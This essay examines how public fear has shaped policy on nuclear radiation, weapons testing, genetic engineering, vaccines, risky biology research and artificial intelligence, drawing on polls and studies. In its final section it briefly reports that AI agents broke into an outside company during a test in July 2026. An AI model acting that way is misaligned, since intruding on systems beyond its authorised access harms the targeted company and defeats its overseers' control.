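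After Chernobyl, fear of radiation did harm in places where the dose was tiny. Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues reported in the British Medical Journal in 1987 that Greece had far fewer births than expected in January 1987. Babies due that month had been conceived around the time of the accident, so postponed conceptions could explain little of the gap. The researchers estimated that women had ended 23% of early pregnancies, or about 2,500 otherwise wanted pregnancies. The dose was below 1 millisievert, less than people receive from natural sources in a year. Even a cautious model would predict less than one additional childhood cancer if all 2,500 children had been born.

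Many Greek obstetricians at first thought abortion was prudent, or gave in to requests from worried patients, so this was not simply a failure of ordinary people to listen to experts. Within a few weeks doctors were better informed and the alarm subsided. British officials made the opposite mistake at around the same time by telling Cumbrian sheep farmers that their restrictions would last only three weeks.

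### Is a small dose dangerous?

Most projections of deaths from radiation rely on the "linear no-threshold" model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. A common estimate is that 1 sievert (1,000 millisieverts) raises a person's chance of dying from cancer by about 5 percentage points, so 10 millisieverts would raise it by 0.05 points. If 10 million people each receive 1 millisievert, the model predicts about 500 deaths, but there would be none if radiation causes cancer only above some threshold higher than 1 millisievert.

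Scientists have good evidence that high doses of radiation cause harm, mainly from survivors of the atomic bombs. At low doses, the additional cancers are too few to stand out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that about 20% of Americans die of solid cancers anyway. A study comparing two groups of equal size, one of which had received an additional dose, would need very large groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard.

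| Additional dose | Predicted cancer deaths per 100,000 people | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 millisieverts | 500 | 100,000 |
| 10 millisieverts | 50 | 10 million |
| 1 millisievert | 5 | 1 billion |

In practice it is even harder, because the groups also differ in how much they smoke and what they eat. Critics of the model point out that cells can repair damaged DNA, so several small doses might do less harm than one large dose. Some even think low doses are good for people. Defenders reply that the repairs sometimes fail. According to a 2020 analysis that the NRC cites, any threshold would probably be no higher than 10 millisieverts, while American workers are allowed up to 50 in a year.

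Some critics unfairly blame the model for public panic. Under the model, harm is proportional to dose, so a tiny dose carries a tiny risk. Someone who hears "no safe dose" and concludes that every dose is a serious danger is making the mistake Sunstein calls probability neglect. Anyone who had used the model to calculate the risk in Greece would have thought the abortions there unwise.

The model has more influence on regulation. Because it treats no dose as free of risk, regulators have required nuclear plants and hospitals to keep doses below the legal limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). To judge what is reasonable, the NRC values the avoidance of 10 millisieverts to one person at $5,200. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, that is about $10 million for each death prevented, which is similar to the figure regulators use for other dangers. But some companies spend far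 more than that benchmark, and the NRC now says that dose reduction has often had no sensible stopping point.

In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model, and defended ALARA as a requirement to take only reasonable measures. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider both the model and ALARA. The order also set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. In the summer of 2026, the NRC proposed a rule that would keep the linear model, because the agency found no suitable alternative and no scientific agreement on a threshold. The rule would drop ALARA and require specific protective measures as doses approach the limits.

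The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the change only removes ambiguity and does not alter exposure standards (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*). This is mostly true of the main limits, but the proposal would also let companies apply for higher public limits in particular cases and let some workers exceed the annual limit if their average over several years stayed low enough. Scientific American's *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* notes that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the agency of giving in to political pressure. The accusation has some merit, since a presidential order prompted the review and the agency's account of the science had changed little since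 2021. The agency may still be right in its complaint about wasteful spending.

The stakes of the NRC's new rule are smaller than either side suggests, at least for existing plants. The NRC argues that pursuing low radiation doses too far may harm society more than the doses themselves, by holding back nuclear power. Yet it expects the rule to save the whole industry only about $9.5 million a year. Even if all the savings went to the country's roughly 95 power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. Designers of new reactors might save more, for instance on shielding, and the agency could not quantify every benefit.

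The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA. Speakers at a meeting covered by the American Institute of Physics expected the NRC to complete its rules in November 2026. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that in October the agency completed its first major reactor rule under the order. That rule concerns the use of test data from government demonstration reactors rather than ALARA.

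### Why opinion has warmed

The regulators are loosening their rules while public support for nuclear power is unusually high. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans in favour of it rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that support for building more plants grew from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, and that it rose among both Republicans and Democrats. In Japan, a 2023 poll by the newspaper Asahi Shimbun found 51% in favour of restarting reactors, the first majority since the Fukushima accident. When Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, 59% of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD thought the decision was wrong.

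Radiation did not become less dangerous in those years, so opinion must have changed for other reasons. One is probably the price of energy, which rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Another is climate change, which gave people on the left a reason to reconsider a technology many of them had opposed. More recently, American politicians have promoted reactors as a way to power data centres. These benefits may also have made nuclear power seem less risky, through the affect heuristic. The last major accident was in 2011, and many young adults hardly remember it, which may also have contributed.

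Countries that depend on nuclear power seem to accept it fairly easily. The Kennan Institute observes that the nations nearest to Chernobyl appear less affected by the memory of the disaster. Ukraine gets more than half its electricity from reactors. This fits the idea that visible benefits reduce fear, though a country without cheap alternatives may also keep its reactors despite fearing them.

None of these reasons makes the new support very secure. Energy prices can fall, and another accident would remind people of the danger. Support in a poll may also disappear when a company proposes a reactor or a waste store nearby. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that building plants requires sustained public confidence, and that Chernobyl and Fukushima led people to associate nuclear accidents with corruption and secrecy. If that is right, a government that appears to loosen safety rules for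 political reasons could lose the support it needs to build plants.

### Fallout and the test ban

In the 1950s people had a different reason to worry about radiation. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and wind carried the fallout around the world. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

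Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that behaves in the body like calcium, caused particular alarm. It fell on grass, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk and absorbed the strontium into their bones and teeth. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, began collecting baby teeth to measure it, and they gathered about 320,000 over the next 12 years. In 1961 the physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, published results in Science showing that strontium-90 levels were rising.

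By then protesters in several countries were demanding an end to testing. In July 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to support a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that would ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He spoke of children with cancer in their bones and leukaemia in their blood. The three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August, and the US Senate later approved it by 80 votes to 19.

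The links between fear and safety are fairly easy to see in this case. People feared fallout and demanded an end to the tests that caused it. Their governments signed a treaty to stop those tests and kept to it, and fallout levels then fell. But the governments also had other motives. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened their leaders, and both superpowers hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop the bomb. The superpowers also gave up rather little, because the treaty allowed underground testing, and both went on to carry out most of their nuclear tests that way. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the open air for years. Public fear probably did more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race.

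Fallout posed a small risk to each child, which may make the fear look exaggerated, but it reached about 3.2 billion people. At the peak in 1963, it gave the average person about 0.11 millisieverts a year, roughly a twentieth of the dose from natural sources. Under the linear no-threshold model, that one year's dose would eventually kill around 18,000 people worldwide. The superpowers had an alternative that released far less radiation, so it made sense to use it.

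If such small doses are harmless, those deaths would never have occurred, and the worry about baby teeth was largely misplaced. But anyone who counts those deaths should also count deaths from small doses after reactor accidents, because it is inconsistent to use the model for bombs and not for power stations, or the reverse.

### Would people object to using the bomb?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that each side fears the other's retaliation. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that deterrence alone does not explain this. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, for example, although North Vietnam had none. She thinks people came to regard nuclear weapons as morally different from others, partly because of the public movements against them, and that American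 leaders felt bound by this view even when they disagreed with it. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, which suggests that they saw it as an obstacle.

That is good evidence that leaders believed in the taboo, but weaker evidence that the public would have objected. Leaders had other reasons for restraint in Korea and Vietnam, including a shortage of suitable targets and the risk of a wider war with the Soviet Union or China.

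In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino used a survey experiment to test public support for using a nuclear weapon. They asked Americans to imagine a war that Iran had started by attacking an American warship. The United States could continue a ground invasion in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender. About 56% preferred to drop the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill 2 million. In both versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike.

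Another version replaced the nuclear bomb with conventional bombing that would also kill 100,000 civilians. About two-thirds of respondents preferred this to the invasion, roughly 11 points more than preferred the nuclear strike. That gap measures how much people objected to the weapon itself, and it is much smaller than the share who accepted mass killing in either version.

In an earlier experiment, published with Daryl Press in 2013, Americans chose between nuclear and conventional missiles for destroying a terrorist group's weapons laboratory. When both were equally likely to work, only about one in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear missiles were twice as likely to work, about half did. So most people preferred not to use nuclear weapons, but many set that preference aside for a better chance of success, which they would not have done if they held a true taboo.

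The respondents did not see pictures of burned children or hear allies and generals object, as they would in a real crisis. Tannenwald's argument is also largely about leaders, who may feel the taboo more strongly than voters do. But Iran had no nuclear weapons in the scenario, so the respondents had little reason to fear retaliation, and many of them saw no decisive objection to using the bomb. Americans had demanded an end to nuclear tests when fallout was reaching their own children's teeth, but their fear would probably be a much weaker restraint on a strike against a distant city in a country that could not retaliate.

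## Genetic engineering and vaccines: what fear delayed and what it made safer

Biologists themselves raised the first alarm about genetic engineering, before any accident. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms into "recombinant DNA". Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

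### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that research continue, with precautions matched to the likely hazard. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary care, while riskier ones needed a sealed-off laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. A few experiments seemed too dangerous to do yet.

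The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. Scientists then tested some of the fears. In one experiment, they put the DNA of a mouse virus into gut bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected with the virus than mice given the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years it had exempted most routine experiments.

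The caution delayed some scientists. In 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert took its work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because the guidelines required the strictest containment, but the samples became contaminated and the trip failed. A Californian group succeeded first with an artificial copy of the gene, for which the rules were less strict. Diabetics could buy the resulting insulin by the end of 1982, so patients did not wait long.

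James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, later regretted it. No recombinant bacterium is known to have started an outbreak, and the pause probably prevented no disasters. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and the rules were easy to undo once the evidence came in. The rules may also have kept Congress from regulating the research by law. Its members introduced several bills to do so in 1977 and passed none of them. The Scientist, looking back after 25 years, called the meeting "contentious and grueling", but that was a fairly minor hardship compared with a law that might have lasted decades.

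Asilomar's biggest omission was deliberate misuse. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to them. Discussing the subject would hardly have stopped that programme, but the scientists spent their effort on an accident that turned out to be very unlikely and said little about people who wanted to make dangerous germs on purpose.

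### The Cambridge review board

The public joined the debate in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the riskier experiments. At the city council's first hearing, on 23 June 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were not scientists (recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). Some experts were afraid too. Gizmodo quotes the Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard as saying she was "frankly terrified at the idea of playing evolution".

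In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It covered only experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the question. Some people wanted a board of supporters and opponents with a few neutral members. The city manager rejected this idea in his letter, in City of Cambridge (1976), because it would have set the members against each other from the start. The people he chose included a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil company.

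They spent months questioning scientists from both sides and then recommended that the research go ahead. The council made their recommendations law in February 1977, as Dalton reported the next day in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The city's conditions went somewhat further than the NIH's. According to the National Library of Medicine, laboratory safety committees had to include a technicians' representative, and staff had to have safety training. These were sensible additions, because technicians would probably have been the first to fall ill if anything had gone wrong.

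The moratorium lasted about seven months. Because of the dispute, Tom Maniatis, a young scientist, moved his laboratory from Harvard to Cold Spring Harbor in New York, and he went on to develop important methods for isolating genes. The Harvard Crimson wrote that the affair's lasting importance was as a precedent for citizens' control over research.

Cambridge Day (2026) goes further and credits the dispute for the biotechnology boom in Kendall Square, the district beside the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Clear local rules may well have reassured companies that the city would not shut them down later. But Kendall Square also had two great universities nearby, and Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, grew near San Francisco without a similar dispute. It is safer to conclude only that openness did the industry no lasting harm.

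The Cambridge case is encouraging for people who want to give frightened citizens evidence and time, because alarmed residents there ended up with a safety rule instead of a ban. But it involved only one board, and the city manager had picked its members partly to avoid a fight. Their decision was also easier in one respect, because the research brought jobs and prestige to their city.

### Who delayed golden rice?

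Genetically modified crops have faced much more opposition, and golden rice is the usual example of the harm fear can do. Its added genes make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. By common estimates, vitamin A deficiency blinds several hundred thousand children a year, and about half of them die within a year of going blind.

*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimated that a ten-year delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million life-years in India. The estimate uses an earlier study's pessimistic scenario, in which the rice would save about 204,000 of the 2.3 million healthy life-years lost each year to vitamin A deficiency, counting years of illness and disability as well as early deaths. Over ten years that comes to about 2 million, or 1.4 million after discounting later years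 at 3% a year.

Next they asked how worried a government would have to be to turn the rice down. They valued a life-year at only $500, which made the rice worth about $2.76 billion to India after costs. A government that waits might learn that its worries were groundless and then approve the rice. They assumed a 50% chance of this and an average wait of ten years, which put the value of waiting at about $1.07 billion. Waiting is therefore the better choice only if the government thinks approval carries hidden costs of more than about $1.69 billion. They treat that sum as a measure of the opponents' power.

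This second step assumes that opposition caused the delay, which critics dispute. If the rice was late because it grew badly, the formula would still give about $1.7 billion, and the opposition would still be blamed for it. The estimate of 1.4 million life-years lost also assumes that the rice would have been ready in 2002. With the other assumptions unchanged, the loss falls to about 660,000 if breeders would have needed until 2007, and to zero if they would have needed until 2012.

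The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call the claim that Golden Rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly" (Washington University in St. Louis, *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*, 2020). The first seeds that breeders in the Philippines received, in 2001, were of a type that Filipino farmers don't grow, so the breeders had to cross the new trait into local varieties. More than a decade later, the best of these crosses still yielded less than the same rice without the trait. Stone said in 2016 that the rice had failed in test plots and that nobody had submitted it for approval (Washington University in St. Louis).

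The nutritional figures support them too. Early Golden Rice had about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, while the improved version that appeared in 2005 had up to about 35. Greenpeace objected that a small child would have to eat several kilograms of the early rice a day to get enough vitamin A. This was an exaggeration, because children get some vitamin A from other food, but a crop with about a twentieth of the later version's beta-carotene would have been a poor remedy in 2002.

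In their reply, *Golden Rice*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) defended the date as the one experienced breeders had expected and blamed regulation for the slow breeding. Inserted genes land at different places in the plant's DNA, and each insertion is a separate "event" that needs its own approval. Because approvals are so expensive, breeders concentrated on a few events and tried them more or less one after another. This is a good argument, because testing many events side by side would probably have exposed one problem sooner. Indian researchers reported in 2017 that one of the main events had disrupted a gene needed for normal growth, which left the plant stunted.

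Golden rice performed badly, and expensive rules made this harder to fix. Public fear contributed to those rules, but nobody has worked out how much faster the breeding would have gone without them. Stone and Glover's evidence comes from the Philippines, where other nutrition programmes had already made progress. The share of Filipino children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008, partly because of supplements and fortified food. India had more to gain from golden rice, but strong opposition kept the crop from getting nearly as far there as it did in the Philippines.

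The case against the opponents is stronger for recent years. The Philippine government allowed commercial planting of the rice in July 2021. Farmers' and environmental groups, including Greenpeace and the farmers' network MASIPAG, went to court in 2022, and in April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024) ruled in their favour. The ruling revoked the planting permit, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the rice. By then breeders had finished their work and regulators had approved the rice, so poor yields in the test plots cannot explain this part of the delay.

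In an earlier case, the Supreme Court ruled on an eggplant modified to resist insects. In December 2015 it permanently banned field trials of the eggplant, citing the risk of irreversible harm, and temporarily stopped new applications for all modified organisms. It set the decision aside seven months later because the trials had finished before the lower court ruled, which left nothing to ban. PhilRice has appealed to the same court over golden rice, and the judges were still reviewing the case in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025).

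The ruling hasn't stopped regulators from approving modified rice. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that they approved a variety with extra iron and zinc in 2026, and that MASIPAG objected to it too.

### Zambia turns away food

The harshest criticism of the fear of genetically modified food concerns Zambia. In 2002 a drought left more than two million Zambians short of food, and the United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified. President Levy Mwanawasa refused the maize and called it poison. His government sent scientists abroad to investigate, then confirmed its refusal in October.

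Americans had been eating this maize for years without any sign of harm. Zambian officials replied that their people ate far more maize than Americans did, often at every meal, and that many were already malnourished. They also worried that farmers would plant some of the grain, which could then cross with local maize and put exports to Europe at risk. Milling the grain first, as several neighbouring countries did, was an easy way to prevent planting, but Zambia refused the milled maize too.

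Aid agencies found other food, many rural Zambians ate cassava, and the mass starvation some had predicted did not happen. The decision was less deadly than its critics often suggest, but it was still reckless because the government could not have been sure that enough other food would arrive in time.

Blaming the Zambian public is also odd, since in at least one place hungry villagers broke into a store and took the maize their government had forbidden. The fear was mostly among officials and campaigners. European consumers contributed to it, because their distaste for modified food meant Zambian exporters could lose sales.

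### Would any benefit be enough?

In the American survey by Scott, Inbar and Rozin, most opponents of genetically modified food said they would prohibit it whatever its benefits. This suggests that supporters of golden rice were optimistic to hope that a crop designed to save children's sight would win people over. The "absolutists" who said this were more easily disgusted than other people, both in general and by the thought of somebody eating modified food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers accounted for people's views of the risks and benefits.

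Insulin is a reason to doubt that such opposition is absolute. Most of the world's supply now comes from genetically modified microbes, and very few people with diabetes refuse it. European surveys have repeatedly found that people accept genetic engineering more readily in medicine than in food. Perhaps they object more to eating its products than to injecting them, or perhaps they accept the technology when it brings them a large personal benefit. Well-fed Europeans gain nothing from golden rice, so they give up nothing by opposing it on principle.

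### Europe loosens its rules

The European Union passed its 2001 law on genetically modified organisms when European consumers were most alarmed about them. According to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), approval for a modified crop often costs tens of millions of euros, which in practice excludes all but large multinational companies. The law has therefore protected large companies from smaller competitors, even though many of the opponents of modified food who wanted it also distrust those companies.

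Gene editing made the EU's 2001 law harder to defend. Editing tools can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, but in 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law still covered edited plants. More than nine in ten of the edits that researchers have reported are small changes. Ordinary tests usually can't distinguish these from natural mutations, so an inspector would have trouble proving that anyone had broken the rules.

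On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a law that divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have checked this, the plants count as conventional. Plants with larger changes go into category 2 and stay under the old rules, with some adjustments. Individual countries may still ban farmers from growing category 2 plants, as Food Safety Magazine noted before the final vote. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* describes the change as regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders made them.

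| Date | What happened to edited plants in the EU |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | The EU's highest court puts them under the 2001 law |
| July 2023 | The European Commission proposes separate rules |
| 17 June 2026 | Parliament and Council adopt the new law |
| 16 July 2026 | The law enters into force |
| 17 July 2028 | The new rules begin to apply |

According to the European Commission, the old rules cover all these plants until July 2028. The old worries also did much to shape the new law. The European Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate weedkiller or make their own insecticide cannot count as category 1, however small the genetic change. This exclusion makes little sense as a judgment about the safety of editing, but more sense as a response to worries about how farmers would use the plants.

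Critics think the law goes too far. *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026) argues that the official criteria are not enough by themselves to show that a plant could have arisen naturally. It also quotes the law's first article, which promises protection "in accordance with the precautionary principle". Supporters and opponents of looser rules can both appeal to that principle, roughly as Sunstein would have predicted.

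The NIH took about three years to start relaxing its rules on recombinant DNA, while the EU will have taken 27 years to relax its law for even some crops. One reason is that an agency can revise its own guidelines, but changing the European law required the agreement of governments and a parliament accountable to voters.

### Refusing vaccines

Slow crop approvals are unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, but widespread vaccine refusal might make one worse. The best-documented examples of harm from refusal come from older diseases.

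In 1974 British doctors described 36 children who had developed neurological problems after whooping cough vaccination. Frightened parents avoided the vaccine, and coverage fell from about 80% to about 30% within a few years. Two large epidemics followed, with well over 100,000 reported cases. In 1998 Eugene Gangarosa and colleagues reported in The Lancet that whooping cough was 10 to 100 times more common in countries where campaigns against the vaccine had disrupted vaccination than in countries that kept coverage high. Later research did not confirm that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage.

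Yet the scare also made vaccination safer. American parents who believed the vaccine had hurt their children helped win a 1986 law that compensates people for vaccine injuries and requires doctors to report suspected ones. Manufacturers developed a new whooping cough vaccine that causes fewer fevers and seizures, but its protection wears off sooner.

Pakistan provides clearer evidence of how distrust affects vaccination. In 2011 newspapers revealed that the CIA had used a sham vaccination campaign in its search for Osama bin Laden. The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann compared vaccination rates across districts before and after the news. Rates fell by 23% to 39% more in districts with strong support for Islamist parties than in those with weak support. These parties had spread the story to discredit vaccines. The vaccines had not changed, so the drop is hard to explain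 without distrust. The parents were wrong about the vaccines, but they had good reason to think someone had lied to them.

The effect of a minority refusing vaccination depends on how contagious the disease is. In a population with no immunity, someone with measles infects around 15 others, so about 14 in every 15 people, or 93%, must be immune to stop it spreading. Only 92.5% of American children starting school in 2024 had received both doses of the measles vaccine, and in 2025 the country had more than 2,000 cases, the most since 1992. For a virus that spreads from each person to three others, two-thirds of the population would need to be immune. A quarter could then refuse a vaccine without keeping the epidemic going, if the vaccine blocks transmission well.

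Covid vaccines did not block the spread of the virus well for long, but they greatly reduced the risk of dying, so people who refused them mostly endangered themselves. Jacob Wallace and colleagues compared deaths among registered voters in Ohio and Florida. Once all adults could get a vaccine, the rate of excess deaths was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and the gap was largest in counties with lower vaccination rates. Other habits may explain part of the gap. Still, cultural cognition seems to have contributed to these deaths, because party loyalty has no bearing on how well a vaccine works.

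### The cancelled mRNA projects

Governments can weaken a country's defences more quickly than citizens can. In August 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced the end of 22 federal projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. These vaccines give the body's cells temporary instructions for making a piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. Their great advantage in a pandemic is that they can be developed quickly. In 2020 Moderna had doses ready for testing about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus.

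Kennedy argued that mRNA vaccines don't protect well against infections of the upper airways, and said the money would go to safer and broader kinds of vaccine. He had a point about infections, which the Covid vaccines prevented only for a while. But the main purpose of a pandemic vaccine is to prevent deaths. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that Covid vaccines of all kinds saved between 14 and 20 million lives in their first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated that they saved only about 2.5 million up to 2024, though even that would make them an enormous success.

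A rough calculation suggests the projects were worth their $500 million cost if they had at least a 1 in 100 chance of bringing a pandemic vaccine forward by a month. This assumes a 2% chance each year of another pandemic as bad as Covid, or about 10% over five years, and that having a vaccine one month sooner would save 50,000 American lives. An earlier vaccine would then save about 5,000 lives in expectation over the five years. American regulators typically value preventing a death at $10 million, so $500 million is a reasonable price for saving 50 lives, which is 1% of 5,000. Companies and other governments are still working on mRNA, which lowers the chance that these projects would have made the difference, but probably not below 1%.

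It is much less clear that public fear caused the cancellation. In a 2023 Pew survey, 88% of Americans said the benefits of the childhood measles vaccine outweighed its risks. Fewer than a quarter of adults took the 2024–25 Covid vaccine, but people can skip a vaccine without demanding that the government stop developing new ones. When Montana legislators proposed a ban on mRNA vaccines in early 2025, the state's Republican-majority House voted it down comfortably.

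Kennedy's years of campaigning against vaccines had earned him a devoted following. He ran for president, withdrew, endorsed Donald Trump and then became health secretary. So the fear that mattered came from a committed minority whose leader gained power through a political bargain. A public information campaign aimed at the average worried parent would have done little about it. Official hostility to vaccines can also create fear, since people who hear the health secretary call a vaccine unsafe have some reason to believe him.

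The effects have spread beyond the 22 projects. The government had already cancelled a contract for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in May 2025. In December an international foundation, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, promised up to $54 million so that a large trial could go ahead. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, because of opposition from American officials. The next month the Food and Drug Administration refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, then reversed its decision about a week later after the company revised its application. Companies deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a trial will have to consider the risk of another such refusal.

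### Experiments that scientists chose not to do

Fear has also led to restraint that may lower the risk of a pandemic. In 2011 two research teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals, hoping to learn which natural strains to watch for. Other scientists were appalled, and early in 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work. The pause ended up lasting a year. In 2014, after a series of safety lapses at American government laboratories, the United States paused funding for similar experiments. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review of each proposal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause and stricter rules.

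Nobody knows how much danger this has avoided, because experts disagree widely about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this kind of work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two teams, calculated in reply that an escape that spread to others would be expected only once in billions of years. His figure relies on every safety measure working as designed, which is hard to believe after the lapses of 2014. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby overestimated the risk a hundredfold, the work would need to produce very valuable knowledge to justify it.

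At first, the people who worried were mostly scientists. After Covid, many other Americans began to worry too, because they suspected that the pandemic had started in a laboratory. That suspicion, whether or not it is correct, helped make the 2025 order popular. Some virologists complain that broad restrictions also delay harmless studies that could help in the next pandemic. The administration tightened the rules on dangerous viruses while cutting support for the fastest method of making vaccines, so an outbreak may have become less likely to begin in an American laboratory but harder to stop.

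The warning about "mirror life" came much earlier in a technology's development. Many of the molecules in living things can be left-handed or right-handed, and all known life uses the same arrangement. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such an organism, which could then spread almost unchecked. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards building one, thought it was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try.

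Their warning is unusually credible because they were arguing against their own research. It is also narrow, leaving scientists free to keep making individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, because a molecule can't reproduce. Patients therefore lose very little if scientists stop before anyone has built a mirror organism, whereas some children may lose their sight with every further year without golden rice. The restraint is voluntary, however, and will be harder to maintain as the work gets easier and more laboratories can do it.

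## Artificial intelligence: whether public fear leads to better or worse policy

In September 2026 several people who build advanced AI warned that it might kill everyone, much as biologists had warned about recombinant DNA in 1974. The biologists had paused their riskiest experiments, but most of the AI developers kept building. By then most Americans were already uneasy about AI, and some had begun to protest and vote against parts of it. Ordinary voters have mostly pushed for measures on everyday concerns, such as electricity bills and children's safety. Rules aimed at catastrophic risk have come mainly from specialists and legislators, and the public has approved of them but given them little attention.

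### Where opinion stands

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, or the reverse. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. The two figures are not quite comparable because in 2021, as Roser mentions in a note, Pew described AI as computer programs for tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, which sounds fairly harmless.

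Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, contains the most alarming figure. The pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. These answers don't show that most Americans expect a catastrophe, because almost anything "could potentially" happen, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be very concerned about it.

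Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast. Most people who think so want it to slow down, not stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. *Will AI harm humans?*, from CBS News, also reports that the public wants to slow AI but not stop it. CBS usually polls volunteers from an online panel, so its result deserves less weight than those in the table, which come from randomly recruited respondents.

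| Survey, 2026 | Adults asked | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | AI's effect on their daily lives | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | Overall view of AI, with a middle answer | 9% positive |
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | Increased use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
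| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | AI's effect on society | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

Much of this worry predates the events that might seem to explain it. Quinnipiac, Gallup and Pew did the first three surveys before July, when AI agents broke into an outside company during a test. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared on 22 September, after two weeks of warnings about extinction. When Quinnipiac repeated its question that month, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. The warnings hardly changed what people expect for themselves, though they may have changed views of the distant future.

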